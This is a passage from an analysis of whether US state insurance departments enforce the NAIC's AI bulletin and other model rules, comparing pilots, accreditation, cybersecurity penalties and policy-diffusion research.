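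The schedule for finishing the text was tight. Nathan Houdek, the Wisconsin commissioner who chairs the group, said in August that the pilot would run through September. He expected a revised version to go out for public comment in early September, before the pilot ended, with a second comment period to follow. The group hoped to adopt the final version at the NAIC's meeting of 14 to 17 November, but it is unclear whether it did. Even if it did, departments usually give 60 days' notice of a market conduct examination, so one announced just after the meeting would not begin until mid-January 2027.

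Even California, which had the most market conduct examiners of any state in 2020, is still finding out what insurers do with AI. It is conducting a separate survey of insurers that, according to Insurance Journal, also covers the role of outside vendors and the effect of AI on insurers' operations.

### What the pilot can show about conduct

The pilot can show whether insurers understand the questions, how long the answers take and whether regulators find them useful. It may also give regulators their first detailed picture of which AI systems these companies use. If an insurer can't produce an inventory of its models, regulators will have found a shortfall on one of the bulletin's more specific items.

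It will be much harder to tell whether the bulletin changed anything. An insurer with a good AI programme in 2026 might have built it because of the bulletin, because its managers worried about lawsuits, or because it had long managed its statistical models carefully. Regulators did not ask the same questions in 2023, so they have no earlier answers to compare. The insurers also know they are in a pilot, and some may have tidied up their records before replying.

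Comparing insurers in the eight adopting states with those in the other four would be a weak test of whether the bulletin improves AI programmes. California and Colorado have their own rules, so only Florida and Louisiana have neither the bulletin nor a substitute. Large insurers also operate in many states and are unlikely to run one AI programme for Virginia and another for Florida. If the bulletin improved their behaviour in Virginia, it probably improved it in Florida too, and the comparison would miss the effect. Small insurers that sell in a single state would make a better test, though they may have few AI systems to examine.

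Regulators would learn more by asking the same companies the same core questions again in 2028. They could then see which insurers had started testing for unfair discrimination or had withdrawn a model after a bad result. They still would not know whether the bulletin, the pilot or something else was responsible, but they would have evidence of a change, which nobody has now. States would have to keep the core questions unchanged, however, and the freedom to alter them is one reason the pilot is easy to join.

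### Two companies with the same policy

Edin Imsirovic of AM Best explained at the August meeting why written answers aren't enough. Two insurers with identical written policies, he said, may govern their AI quite differently from day to day. They can even use the same AI tool with similar controls and end up with different levels of risk, because one has built the tool into its procedures and the other has added it on top of them.

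He thought companies usually drift into the second situation. A trial goes well, more employees start using the tool, and it spreads to other tasks. The company realises only later that the process around the tool hasn't kept up. The written policy might never change, so an examiner who compared it with the bulletin would notice nothing.

Imsirovic suggested looking for evidence that a company acted when monitoring showed a decline in a model's performance, such as by adjusting a threshold, restricting the model's use or adding human review. He called a dashboard that never leads to any change weak evidence. A company that relies on human oversight should be able to produce a case in which a person challenged the system's output, changed it or stopped the process. If a reviewer has approved ten thousand recommendations and rejected none, either the system is extraordinarily accurate or the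 reviewer isn't checking its recommendations carefully.

These checks take far longer than reading a policy. An examiner has to find when something went wrong, trace the company's response and ask whether the reviewer had the time and authority to disagree. At two examinations a year, an examiner might have time for this, but also has to check claims handling, sales practices and complaints.

AI systems can also change after a company has approved them. Imsirovic described tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, on simulated multi-step cyberattacks. Raising the computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, improved performance by 59% without retraining. An insurer could change the risk from a model it already uses by giving the model more time, better tools or wider permissions. An inventory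 that lists only the model's name and approval date would not show these changes.

Agents that act on their own will make the problem worse, though Imsirovic said most insurers were still in early pilots with them. He recommended checking whether the company logs an agent's actions, and whether staff can stop it and return the process to a safe state. These checks are fairly concrete, arguably more so than testing whether a pricing model is fair.

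This is one analyst's judgement, and he gave no figures on how often policy and practice diverge. He was mainly concerned about companies new to AI, since those that started earlier have had longer to develop controls. If he is right, a department with few examiners might do best to start with the newcomers, which the first exhibit could help identify.

### The enforcement record

As of early December 2026, no public fine, order or examination finding appears to rest on the bulletin. The first states issued their versions almost three years ago.

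That matters because many of these departments regularly take formal action against companies over other matters. In 2020 the 25 jurisdictions that later adopted the bulletin issued 734 administrative orders against companies over market conduct, including 447 in Michigan and 91 in Washington. Not all of these were punishments, since some orders merely adopt an examination report.

An AI case could be hard to recognise, because a commissioner who fined an insurer over a faulty claims model would cite one of the older statutes, and the order might not mention the bulletin. Private settlements and confidential reports could hide other cases.

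Delay also explains some of the lack of public findings, because an examination can take many months from the first notice to the final order. An examination of an insurer's behaviour in the second half of 2024, when most adopters had the bulletin in place, might produce a public report in 2026 or 2027. The first finding could well come from the pilot examinations, although a company that has agreed to help test a set of questions may expect some leniency. Delay will explain less of the lack of findings as more time passes.

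A complaint could also lead to an AI case, and complaint investigators could find a faulty AI system sooner than an examiner would. State departments received 246,900 official complaints in 2020 and employed about 600 investigators to handle them, nearly three times their number of market conduct examiners. But a customer who complains about a refused claim usually doesn't know that a model was involved, and the investigator starts with that one file. If the refusal broke the policy's terms, the department can order the insurer to pay without asking how many other claims the insurer refused because of the same model.

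## Why do jurisdictions copy rules they cannot enforce?

Nine of the 25 jurisdictions that adopted the AI bulletin had no market conduct examiners on staff in 2020. They could adopt a rule without the people to enforce it because adopting a bulletin takes few resources, but that does not explain why they wanted to. Political scientists and sociologists have proposed several motives, and each gives a different reason to expect or doubt enforcement.

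### Four ways a policy spreads

*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) examines how laws restricting smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, or young people's access to cigarettes spread among the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000. It estimates the odds, for each year, that a city without a given law would pass it, and tests whether learning, competition, imitation and coercion explain adoption. It measures only adoption, so what follows about enforcement is inference from its account.

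A city learns when its officials adopt a policy because they saw it succeed elsewhere. Such officials should also find out what the policy costs to run, so one would expect them either to budget for enforcement or not to adopt the rule. But Shipan and Volden could not observe whether the policy succeeded in each city, so they used the share of the state's population already living under the law in other cities as a proxy. They found that an extra ten percentage points raised a city's odds of adoption by 49%. The proxy was reasonable for smoking laws, which few cities repealed and which health researchers had found to work. Nobody has comparable evidence on the AI bulletin, so a commissioner who counted its adopters in mid-2024 could learn little more than that the text was easy to adopt.

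Competition between governments can slow or speed the spread of a policy. A city that bans smoking in restaurants may lose diners to the next town, and Shipan and Volden found that cities hesitated when their neighbours had no such law. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) reports the opposite effect with lotteries, which some states started because their residents were crossing the border to buy tickets. A government that worries about losing business has a reason to enforce lightly, since firms can tolerate strict wording if no inspector comes. If uniform rules attract businesses, a state gets that benefit by adopting the text, whether or not it enforces it.

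A city imitates when it adopts a policy to resemble another city, regardless of what the policy does. When Shipan and Volden tested imitation alone, a law in the nearest larger city tripled a city's odds of adopting the same law. Once they allowed for the other explanations, the increase fell to about 58%, mainly because much of the apparent imitation was learning. Small cities imitated most, and the effect disappeared at a population of about 1.2 million. Imitation gives the least reason to expect enforcement, because a city can resemble its neighbour by passing the same law, without inspecting any restaurants.

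Coercion mostly worked against adoption in this study, where state laws that barred cities from acting cut the odds of a local law by 94%. Coercion can also promote adoption, as when states raised their drinking ages to avoid losing federal highway money. A government under that kind of pressure will probably enforce a rule about as far as the coercing body checks. The NAIC puts milder pressure on states through its accreditation programme for solvency regulation.

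The AI bulletin spread too fast for much learning, since many jurisdictions adopted it before anyone could know whether it worked. Its later slowdown looks more like imitation, which Shipan and Volden found to be short-lived. When they lagged their measures by two years, the estimate for imitation fell by nearly half, while those for learning and competition fell by less than a quarter. But the bulletin's adopters copied a text from their own professional association rather than following the biggest states, the four largest of which have not adopted it.

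### Looking legitimate

In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell offered an explanation that fits a professional association better. They asked why organisations in the same field become alike even when this does not make them more effective, a process they called institutional isomorphism, and they described three pressures that cause it. Coercive pressure comes from governments and other bodies that an organisation depends on. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, which leads managers to copy a peer organisation that seems successful. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members train together, attend the same meetings and come to share a view of what a proper organisation should have.

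Insurance commissioners face considerable normative pressure, partly because some of them help draft the models they later adopt. A commissioner in this position may adopt the bulletin because that is what competent colleagues do, without trying to fool anyone.

John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt formal structures partly to gain legitimacy. A school or hospital needs the public, its funders and the courts to regard it as a proper one, so it sets up the offices and procedures they expect. Some of these would disrupt daily work if staff followed them to the letter, but the organisation would lose standing if it dropped them. Managers therefore keep the structure, let staff work much as before, and avoid close inspection, which would expose the difference. This lasting gap between formal policy and practice is called decoupling.

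Both the regulator and the company it regulates can decouple a template rule from practice. An insurance department can issue the bulletin and never ask for a record, while an insurer can write an AI programme and handle claims as it did before. Each gap helps the other last, because the department can point to written programmes as a sign that the bulletin is working, and the insurer has little reason to act on its programme if nobody asks about it.

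### Why failure can persist

In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) apply these ideas to poor countries that have spent decades on reform without getting much better at running schools, courts or budgets. They call the problem isomorphic mimicry, which means copying the outward form of a working institution without gaining its function.

In their account, a public agency can win support either by producing good results or by resembling agencies that do so elsewhere. Foreign donors have to show progress by the end of the year, so they tend to count money spent, training sessions held and reforms passed. A new law is visible the day it passes, but whether it works depends on millions of separate encounters, such as classroom lessons, that donors cannot watch. The head of an agency therefore gains more by copying an approved model than by trying something local that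 might fail, and front-line staff find it safer to follow procedure than to solve problems. When results stay poor, the usual response is a better policy, more training or more money for the same structure, all of which sound sensible but can leave the agency still failing.

One example is a modern courthouse in the Solomon Islands that cost millions of dollars. Judges used it twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases grew. In India, researchers found in 1996 that 48% of teachers were absent from rural schools in the states they surveyed. The government launched a national programme in 2001 with larger budgets and more teacher training. When the researchers returned in 2008, enrolment had risen, but their preliminary figure for absence was still 48%.

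Pritchett and colleagues also estimate how long weak states would need to catch up with Singapore at their average rate of progress since independence. Haiti would need about 1,770 years, but this figure averages three indicators that range from 583 to 4,080 years. The exact number therefore means very little, though progress has plainly been slow. Because they do not compare states that copied a lot with states that copied less, their evidence that weakness persists is stronger than their evidence that mimicry causes it. They also accept that copying works well for problems with a universal technical solution, such as a vaccine.

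Like aid donors, the NAIC makes the adoption of a rule easier to see than its enforcement. Its map of states that have adopted the AI bulletin makes the others stand out, but an outsider would struggle to find out whether an adopting state has ever asked an insurer for its AI records.

### Too much, too soon

Pritchett and colleagues call their second mechanism premature load bearing. A government sets up an agency on a foreign pattern and immediately expects it to do everything the original does. The agency cannot manage the work and fails in public. Support for reform falls, and the staff never learn on easier tasks. The copied form contributes by making the agency look ready. In Mozambique, officials said that new public finance laws required management skills their departments did not have, and that nobody had asked them what they needed. Assessors gave the system an average of B for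 its laws and procedures and C for practice.

Premature load bearing is a plausible but loosely defined idea. Pritchett and colleagues give no measure of how much work is too much for an agency, so the problem is easy to diagnose after the agency has failed but hard to predict.

American insurance departments have examined companies for generations, but examining AI is new to most of them. An examiner who suddenly has to judge pricing models as well may only check that the insurer has an AI policy. The NAIC's pilot requires less of departments. Pritchett and colleagues think reformers often avoid this kind of scaling down because it looks unambitious.

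### Who copies?

Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018), in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, tested whether legislatures with fewer resources copy more. They collected nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that spread among the states between 1982 and 2014. For each law, they calculated its similarity to the law of every state that had acted earlier, and kept the highest score. The measure, cosine similarity, treats a bill as a list of word counts:

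$$\text{similarity}(A,B)=\frac{\sum_i A_i B_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i A_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i B_i^2}}$$

Here $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the number of times word $i$ appears in each bill. Two bills that use the same words in the same proportions score 1, and two that share no words score 0. If one bill contained only "infant" three times and "hospital" four times, and the other had these counts reversed, the score would be 24/25, or 0.96. The researchers multiplied the scores by 100.

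The method can miss changes that matter. It ignores word order, and the researchers removed numerals first, so a bill that cut the fine from $10,000 to $100 but was otherwise identical would score the same as an exact copy. Oklahoma's 2011 "stand your ground" law scored 88 against Florida's, although Oklahoma had added protection for people who use deadly force in self-defence at work.

Legislatures with fewer resources copied more. On an index that combines staff, session length and legislators' pay, moving from New Hampshire's level, the lowest, to California's, the highest, lowers the predicted score by about 21 points. On a second index, the drop is about 14 points. When the researchers included the three measures separately in the same model, only staff spending had a clear effect. They call this result suggestive because it lost statistical significance in a model better suited to their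 data. The existence of a model bill raised the score by about nine points.

A later study of 18 policies, *Complexity, resources and text borrowing in state legislatures* (Hansen and Jansa, 2020), complicated this result. Legislatures with few resources rewrote complex policies about as much as well-funded ones did, which suggests that they save effort on simple bills. The evidence on individual legislators also conflicts. Mary Kroeger found that members with more experience and resources were more likely to introduce model bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of conservative legislators and companies (as described in LSE, 2015). Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, who also studies ALEC, found that less experienced lawmakers rely more on copied bills.

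Legislative staff don't enforce the laws they help draft, so a state can have too few drafters and still have enough examiners, or the reverse. New Hampshire's legislature ranked last for resources, yet the state's insurance department recently reached a ten-year high in market conduct examinations.

The largest count of copied bills comes from a two-year investigation that the Center for Public Integrity, USA Today and The Arizona Republic published in 2019. A dozen reporters searched interest groups' websites and interviewed lobbyists to list more than 2,100 model bills. An algorithm then compared these with nearly a million bills, most of them introduced between 2010 and October 2018. At least 10,000 bills were almost entirely copied, and more than 2,100 of those became law. A separate search for shared phrases, described in the Online Journalism Awards' *copy paste legislate*, flagged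 about 60,000 bills.

The 10,000 copies are only about 1% of the bills searched, but the true number is certainly higher, because many groups keep their models private and the algorithm missed bills that reworded a model's ideas. The interviews are more worrying than the count, because 20 of the more than 50 sponsors said they didn't know where their bill came from or claimed to have written at least part of it. One Pennsylvania legislator was stunned to learn that he had sponsored 72 copied bills. Sponsors who don't know where a bill came from probably haven't asked who will enforce it.

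Some copied laws had little to enforce. Forty-one states passed "Right to Try" laws, which let dying patients seek experimental drugs, although the federal drug regulator already approved more than 90% of such requests. Arizona copied a law that lets people sue over harm from occupational licensing rules, and the head of the institute behind the model law acknowledged that nobody had sued under it. Many other copied laws restrict lawsuits against companies, and these work without an examiner because a company's lawyer will cite them in court.

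### The case for copying

A legislature that cannot copy a law may end up without one. David Schultz, a political scientist, told the Star Tribune that Minnesota's part-time legislature and thin research staff make it especially open to model bills. The same shortages would make it hard for the state to draft a good rule from scratch. Copying can also be prudent, because the copied text may already have survived a court challenge. A researcher writing for LSE (2016) found that legislators borrow more exact wording from laws that courts have declared constitutional.

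A common text also gives firms one standard, and it may let states without enough examiners benefit from other states' work. If Connecticut's examiners find that an insurer's claims model discriminates unfairly, the insurer will probably fix it everywhere, partly because 24 other commissioners with much the same text could act on the finding. Customers in Alaska would then benefit from an examination that Alaska did not carry out. This is perhaps the best reason for a state without examiners to adopt the bulletin, though the benefit is lost if every state waits for another to do the checking.

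Copied laws can also become useful later, when a more energetic commissioner takes office or a scandal leads to a larger budget. Legislatures rarely return to a subject, and a commissioner can hardly ask for money to enforce a rule that does not exist. This argument is strong for model acts, which create duties and penalties. It is weaker for the AI bulletin, which gives commissioners no new powers, although insurers can no longer claim that they were not warned.

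There is some evidence that copied laws work. Route Fifty (2022) reports on a study by Joshua Jansa and Robert Dorrell of state laws on bullying, youth vaping and organ donation. They compared how much text each state had copied with outcomes such as survey answers and donor registrations, and found that copying reduced success by about 12%. Jansa said that having the policy still gets a state "most of the way there". He suspects that copying skips the negotiations in which people spot practical problems and come to support a law, but the study did not test this. The difference may also arise because states that write their own laws care more about the problem. Schools, shops and donor registries already existed to carry out these policies, so the reduction may be larger for copied rules that need specialist examiners.

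Mimicry may do some good even in poor countries. Terence Wood, then a doctoral student who had worked on New Zealand's aid programme, praised an earlier paper by Pritchett and his co-authors in Devpolicy's *Isomorphic mimicry* (2011) but thought it too gloomy. He argued that health and education had improved in most of the poorest countries even where governance had not, so copied institutions might work well enough to allow some progress.

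The disagreement is about whether adopting a rule increases or reduces the pressure to build enforcement. The AI bulletin has done some of both. Regulators later wrote examination questions, which they might not have done without it. But the bulletin also gave Iowa's commissioner an argument for putting off a model law.

### Telling mimicry from a first step

When a state adopts a rule it cannot yet enforce, it may be taking a sensible first step or only mimicking other states. The difference should show when the state next has money or evidence to act on. If adoption was a first step, adopters should add examiners, training or access to specialists faster than similar states that did not adopt. Mimics should spend about the same on enforcement as those non-adopters, and respond to criticism by adopting another text.

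A complaint would better test whether a lack of staff explains weak enforcement. Suppose a customer brings an adopting state good evidence that an insurer's model is wrongly refusing claims. Even a department with one analyst can send a letter asking for the test results listed in the bulletin. A department that sends the letter is probably doing what it can with few staff, but a lack of examiners is a poor excuse for one that has the evidence and still doesn't ask.

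So far, only weak evidence supports the first step. Eight of the 25 adopters joined the NAIC's pilot, compared with four of the 26 other states. Chance could easily produce this difference, and joining a pilot is itself a visible reform. Later staffing figures would be better evidence because they could show whether the adopters hired examiners faster than the other states.

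## What happened when earlier insurance model acts spread?

State insurance departments nearly tripled their number of financial analysts, from 165 to 471, in the decade after the NAIC began inspecting them, according to *Insurance Regulation* (2001), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The inspections are part of the NAIC's accreditation programme, in which outside reviewers check a state's solvency laws and the staff who apply them. Most NAIC templates come without this check, and several have been in force long enough to compare with those accreditation covers.

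### How solvency regulation got its inspectors

Between 1986 and 1992, 276 American insurers became insolvent. Congress opened an inquiry in May 1988, and the NAIC began discussing a response that September, according to NAIC's *Financial Regulation Standards and Accreditation Program* (2026). The association already had numerous model laws on solvency, but states had adopted them inconsistently. It settled on standards in June 1989 and a year later created a programme to certify state insurance departments that met them. State regulators presumably had a strong motive to make this work, since Congress could have put insurance supervision under federal control.

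The standards now come in four parts. Part A lists 22 legal requirements for ordinary insurers, covering, for example, how much capital an insurer must hold and the commissioner's right to inspect its books. For many of these requirements, the state must have enacted an NAIC model or something "substantially similar". The other three parts cover the state's insurance department. Part B requires enough qualified staff to analyse and examine insurers, specialists for complicated cases, supervisors who review the work, and procedures for acting on bad findings. Part C covers training, minimum qualifications and the department's ability to keep good staff. Part D covers how the department vets new insurers and changes of ownership. A state that copies every model law but does not staff its department should therefore fail.

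Each department undergoes a full review every five years. About a year beforehand, reviewers do a first check of the department's financial analysis and examinations for weak spots. The department then fills in a self-evaluation, and NAIC lawyers review its statutes. A team of three to eight people, whom the NAIC pays by the hour, usually spends three to five days at the department. They read the files on selected insurers, interview staff and talk to the commissioner. In the years between full reviews, the department sends in an updated self-evaluation. A committee of regulators from across the country decides the outcome in private. It can put a department on probation, or suspend or revoke its accreditation. The department can appeal against a suspension or revocation.

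Losing accreditation doesn't take away any of a department's legal powers, but much of the burden falls on insurers domiciled in the state. An insurer answers mainly to its home regulator, but other states where it does business can examine it too. Those states may instead accept the home department's report if that department was accredited when it did the examination. NAIC's *Accreditation* (2023) describes this reliance as a large saving for regulators and companies. Fogel's *Insurance Regulation* (1993), GAO testimony to a House subcommittee, reported that some states had passed laws to refuse most reports from unaccredited departments from January 1994. An insurer whose home state lost its accreditation could then face several examinations instead of one, which gives insurers a reason to want their home regulator properly staffed.

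The NAIC's procedure for accreditation standards requires some attention to enforcement, unlike its ordinary procedure for model laws. Anyone proposing a new standard must estimate, where possible, what enforcement would involve for state departments, and must report on the experience of states that already have the rule. This care slows the process, and a new legal standard normally takes at least four years to come into force.

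### What GAO found behind the certificates

GAO doubted the accreditation programme from the start. *Insurance Regulation* (1991) pointed out that the NAIC had no authority to make a state adopt or enforce anything. A year later, GAO told Congress that accreditation was "not yet a credible mechanism" for showing that a state's insurance department regulated its insurers adequately.

By June 1993 the NAIC had accredited 19 states. Fogel and his colleagues read the reviewers' papers on the ten that had passed in 1992. The NAIC had accredited seven of these even though the reviewers' papers showed that state examiners did not generally follow its handbook in areas crucial to solvency. The reviewers had noted, for example, that examiners relied on insurers' unverified figures and did too little to test whether companies had set aside enough money for claims.

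Fogel also found that every accredited state's laws differed from the models somewhere. The NAIC had mostly not defined how much a state's laws could differ and still count as "substantially similar". In October 1991 it tried to be strict about one provision, which limited how large a dividend an insurer could pay without approval. Regulators had added the provision after a parent company drained its insurers to service its own debt. But several states with weaker limits were already accredited, and the NAIC backed down and approved a number of alternatives.

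GAO still thought the programme was worth having, and Fogel's main complaint was that the NAIC moved too slowly and applied its standards too gently. A large fraud then exposed a more serious weakness. For about eight years, until May 1999, Martin Frankel, a financier who later pleaded guilty, looted insurers he secretly controlled. He took about $200 million, and seven companies failed. Tennessee and Mississippi were the home regulators of four of them, and the NAIC had accredited both states in 1994, when the fraud was already under way. Both states had the legal power to vet anyone buying an insurer, as accreditation required, but reviewers had no standard for judging how well a department used that power.

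Reviewers knew about the fraud when they returned to Tennessee in February 2000. The department's examiners had missed it twice at one company before a third examination uncovered the theft, and the reviewers gave the third examination good marks. According to GAO, reviewers marked each element of a department's work out of 5. To pass, the department needed an average of at least 3.0 in each section, with no element below 1.0. In the section on financial analysis, Tennessee scored 4.24 for reporting serious findings and 1.54 for acting on them. The 1.54 was above the minimum for a single element, but the eight elements averaged 2.98, just below the required 3.0, so the NAIC suspended Tennessee's accreditation in March.

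Tennessee won it back in September. This time the reviewers found no serious problems at the companies they sampled, and under the rules a department in that position automatically received a 4 for both reporting and action. Replacing the two corresponding February scores with 4s and leaving the other six unchanged raises the average to about 3.26. Tennessee may well have improved over the summer, but it could have passed under this scoring even if it had not.

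Mississippi kept its accreditation even though its analysts had failed for years to notice that one insurer's assets were missing. The review team's leader wrote that "no serious failing in regulatory duties and responsibilities was noted" in that company's files. The review fell short partly because reviewers spent no more than a week on site, whereas Tennessee's state auditors spent about a year on their own investigation and found far more. The NAIC objected that even a well-designed system can miss a deliberate fraud, and that one case is a poor measure of a whole department. Both points are reasonable, but regulators had missed this fraud for nearly eight years despite many warning signs in their own files.

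By July 2001 the committee had considered 99 reviews, two of which, Tennessee's and Washington's, ended in suspension. The NAIC suspended two more states, New York because its legislature had declined to pass two required laws and West Virginia because it had not undergone its review. So the programme was fairly reliable at catching a missing statute, but much less reliable at catching a department that had the right statutes and failed to use them. GAO also objected that commissioners set the standards, run the departments under review and judge the results. Commissioners still do all three, and a state can still object to individual reviewers.

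### Accreditation today

In January 2026, all 50 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands held NAIC accreditation. The NAIC re-accredited ten states in 2025, and in August 2026 its committee voted to continue the accreditation of Arkansas, the District of Columbia, Indiana and Michigan, according to Forvis Mazars' *August 2026 NAIC Related Activity* (2026). The NAIC has also closed the gap that the Frankel case exposed, since Part D now covers how departments vet buyers. But because every state is accredited, accreditation doesn't distinguish strong departments from adequate ones.

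Insolvencies fell after the programme began. GAO counted 109 between 1993 and 2000, or about 14 a year, compared with about 39 a year over the previous seven years. Several things probably contributed, including the stronger economy of the 1990s. The growth in analysts is better evidence of the programme's effect because reviewers check staffing directly, though departments might have hired more people after a wave of failures even without the programme. The clearest achievement is uniformity of law. GAO's *State Insurance Regulation* (2002) credits the NAIC with considerable progress in this area.

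Congress still questions whether state supervision is good enough. In September 2026 the NAIC had to defend its oversight of insurers' private credit investments to Senator Elizabeth Warren (*Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren*, Insurance Journal, 2026).

### Market conduct, which accreditation leaves out

The same departments also examine how insurers treat their customers, but accreditation reviewers don't look at that work. GAO's *Insurance Regulation* (2003) describes how uneven it was. Of the 50 jurisdictions that reported on their market conduct work for 2001, nine carried out no market conduct examinations at all. Fourteen had no market conduct examiners on staff, although four of these used full-time contractors. (By the NAIC's count for 2020, 18 had none on staff.)

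In 2001, California examined about one in ten of its insurers, Ohio about one in 40, and Indiana about one in 440 (four of 1,771). Michigan completed no separate market conduct examinations, but its financial examiners looked at the treatment of customers during 37 solvency examinations, with little or no training for this. An official in another state doubted that one person could do both jobs well, because a solvency examiner likes to see low expenses, while a market conduct examiner may conclude that the company should pay its customers more.

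States could have made up for this by relying on each other's examinations, as they do for solvency. But in the nine states GAO visited, examiners read only the files of customers living in their own state, and each state chose companies and ran examinations in its own way, so one state's report was of limited use to another. Some insurers had several states examining them at once, while others had none.

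The states already had a text, the NAIC's market conduct handbook, which dates from 1975. Most states used it to some extent, but few were required to, and it set no firm standard for when to examine a company. GAO recommended that the NAIC and the states agree on common standards and find a way to get every state to adopt them.

The NAIC's closest equivalent to that mechanism is a voluntary certification programme, whose requirements were up for adoption only in June 2023. So far it consists mainly of self-assessment. A department that submits a report on itself automatically receives provisional certification, whatever the report's quality. According to the NAIC's *Market Regulation Certification (D) Working Group* (2025), 22 jurisdictions had done so by December 2025, three short of the NAIC's goal. Regulators from other states are assessing the reports. Michigan has provisional certification,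 although its representative told the working group that the department had concerns about some of the legal powers the programme calls for.

At the same meeting the group adopted a standard for market analysis, the desk work that helps a department decide which insurers to examine. The standard called for 30 reviews. Some departments with few resources had worried that they could not complete that many, so the group made it voluntary. The chair, Bryan Stevens, is the only person in Wyoming's department who does market analysis, and he thought he could reach 30 under a broadened definition of a review.

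The group also discussed a version closer to accreditation, in which NAIC teams would review up to 12 departments a year and each department would renew its certification every five years. The NAIC's *Market Regulation Certification (D) Working Group* page lists this step as "on Hold" in the proposed work for 2027. Even if the NAIC revives it, a department could leave at any time, and the plan has no equivalent of the duplicate examinations that insurers from an unaccredited state may face.

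### One cybersecurity rule, two enforcement records

New York's Department of Financial Services brought in a cybersecurity regulation in March 2017. Later that year, the NAIC adopted its Insurance Data Security Model Law, which drew on New York's regulation. Both require companies to assess their risks, keep a written security programme and report serious incidents to their regulator. The two texts are similar enough to allow a useful comparison of what different regulators did with them.

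CompassMSP (2026), a technology vendor, lists 27 states and Puerto Rico as having adopted the model law by March 2026, and attributes the list to the NAIC. It also says New York, California, Texas and New Jersey have "moved forward", though none of them is on the list. The total of 28 is approximate, because the NAIC's own map, *Implementation of Model Act #668* (2026), carries the same caveat about completeness as its map of the AI bulletin.

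New York has enforced its regulation repeatedly. In March 2021 a mortgage lender agreed to pay $1.5 million (Akin Gump, *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Millions of Dollars in Penalties*, 2021). In November 2024 two large insurers agreed to pay $11.3 million after thieves took personal details from online car insurance quotes and used them to file fraudulent unemployment claims (LexBlog). In October 2025 the state's Department of Financial Services announced another $19 million in penalties against eight car insurers, again over data stolen through online quotes (Friedman, *New York regulator fines eight auto insurance companies for data security breaches*, 2025).

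Dental insurance businesses have also paid. National Law Review's *NYDFS Settles With Healthplex for $2 Million Over Inadequate Cybersecurity Measures* (2025) describes one settlement, and Willkie's *NYDFS reaches $2.25 million cybersecurity settlement with Delta Dental* (2026) describes another. These five announcements total about $36 million, nearly all of it from insurance businesses. The full total is higher because the department has brought other cases.

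None of the 28 jurisdictions that adopted the model law appears to have issued a public penalty under it. Small fines and private settlements may have escaped notice, but a penalty as large as New York's is less likely to have done so.

A lack of information about violations probably doesn't explain the difference. Most of New York's cases followed a data breach, which companies there must report within 72 hours, and insurers under the model law must also notify their commissioner. But New York's department then checks whether the company's security programme was as good as the company had certified. In one 2021 case, its charges included false certification for three years in a row. Wiley Connect's *Cyber Enforcement Hits Hard* interprets the $19 million in penalties as a sign that the department looks at the whole compliance programme as well as the breach.

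Staffing explains part of the difference. In 2020 New York had more market conduct examiners than any state on the vendor's list, but only one more than Missouri. Missouri appears to be a recent adopter, so its lack of cases may mean little. The number of market conduct examiners is probably the wrong measure, because New York's department set up a specialist cybersecurity division in 2019. The department also supervises banks and other lenders, so it can spread the cost of those specialists over more companies than an ordinary insurance department could.

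The size of New York's market is a weaker explanation. A breach there can affect many people, as when the insurers in the 2024 settlement exposed the data of more than 120,000 New Yorkers. But large car insurers sell in many states, so other commissioners probably had residents with similar complaints. New York has also fined a small company. Data Protection Report's *NYDFS levies $250,000 fine on licensee for inadequate cyber risk assessment* (2026) describes the fine against Order Express, whose annual revenue is below $7.5 million. The fine was at least 3.3% of the company's annual revenue.

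The remaining explanations are the regulator's will to enforce and the law it has to work with. New York's department wrote its own regulation and has called it "nation-leading", according to Pillsbury, so it would look foolish if it never enforced it. A commissioner working from the NAIC's text has less at stake. Commissioners may also have weaker penalties available, since the model law leaves penalties to each state's general statute. Will and specialist staff together probably explain most of the difference, but their effects are hard to separate because a department that wants to enforce a rule will try to hire people who can.

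The penalties show that New York checks compliance, but they are poor evidence of whether insurers now protect data better. The department can take years to finish a case, so even a recent penalty may be for conduct that occurred before earlier fines could have deterred it. Healthplex, for example, settled in August 2025 over a breach in 2021.

### Annuities: a federal reward for adopting the text

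An annuity is a contract in which an insurer takes a customer's savings and promises income in return, often in retirement. Agents usually earn a commission on the sale, and a customer who withdraws money early may have to pay a large charge. The NAIC's model regulation on annuity sales is meant to stop agents from recommending unsuitable contracts. Since a 2020 revision, it has required agents to act in the customer's best interest, disclose how they are paid and record the reasons for a recommendation. Insurers must supervise the sales. Nearly every state has adopted a version of it.

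Federal law gave states an unusually strong incentive to adopt the NAIC's annuity sales rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission had tried to regulate many indexed annuities, whose returns depend on a stock market index, as securities. Under a provision of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, these products can stay outside federal securities regulation if the state adopts sales rules at least as strict as the NAIC's and matches each revision within five years. An insurer can also qualify by following the NAIC's standard nationwide. The deadline for matching the 2020 revision was February 2025. Insurers that preferred state supervision therefore had good reason to support the rule in state legislatures.

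Congress tied this reward to the wording of a state's rules, so a state can earn it without showing that it employs anyone who can review a sale. Accreditation doesn't make up for this, because the NAIC's list of required laws includes neither the annuity regulation nor the data security model.

State departments discipline agents over annuity sales, but there appears to be no public national count of penalties under the rule, so it is unclear whether states enforce it well or hardly at all. The NAIC's market regulation committee did not include annuity sales among its three priorities for 2025, which concerned pharmacy benefit managers, cybersecurity incidents and unlicensed sellers.

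A bad sale is also hard to prove. An examiner has to decide whether the contract suited the customer's age, savings and need for cash when they signed. The customer may notice a problem only years later, when they try to withdraw money. The agent's written reasons help if someone at the department reads them and is willing to disagree.

### Text, staff and outside review

| Template | Text adopted | Outside review of the regulator | Checks carried out | Evidence that conduct changed |
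|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvency standards | 53 jurisdictions | Every five years | Yes, of uneven quality in early reviews | Fewer insolvencies, with several possible causes |
| Market conduct handbook | Most states use some of it | Not yet | Nine jurisdictions did none in 2001 | None |
| New York cybersecurity regulation | One state | None | Yes, with at least $36 million in penalties | Unclear |
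| Data security model law | About 28 jurisdictions | None | No public penalties apparent | None |
| Annuity sales rule | Nearly all states | None | No national count | None |

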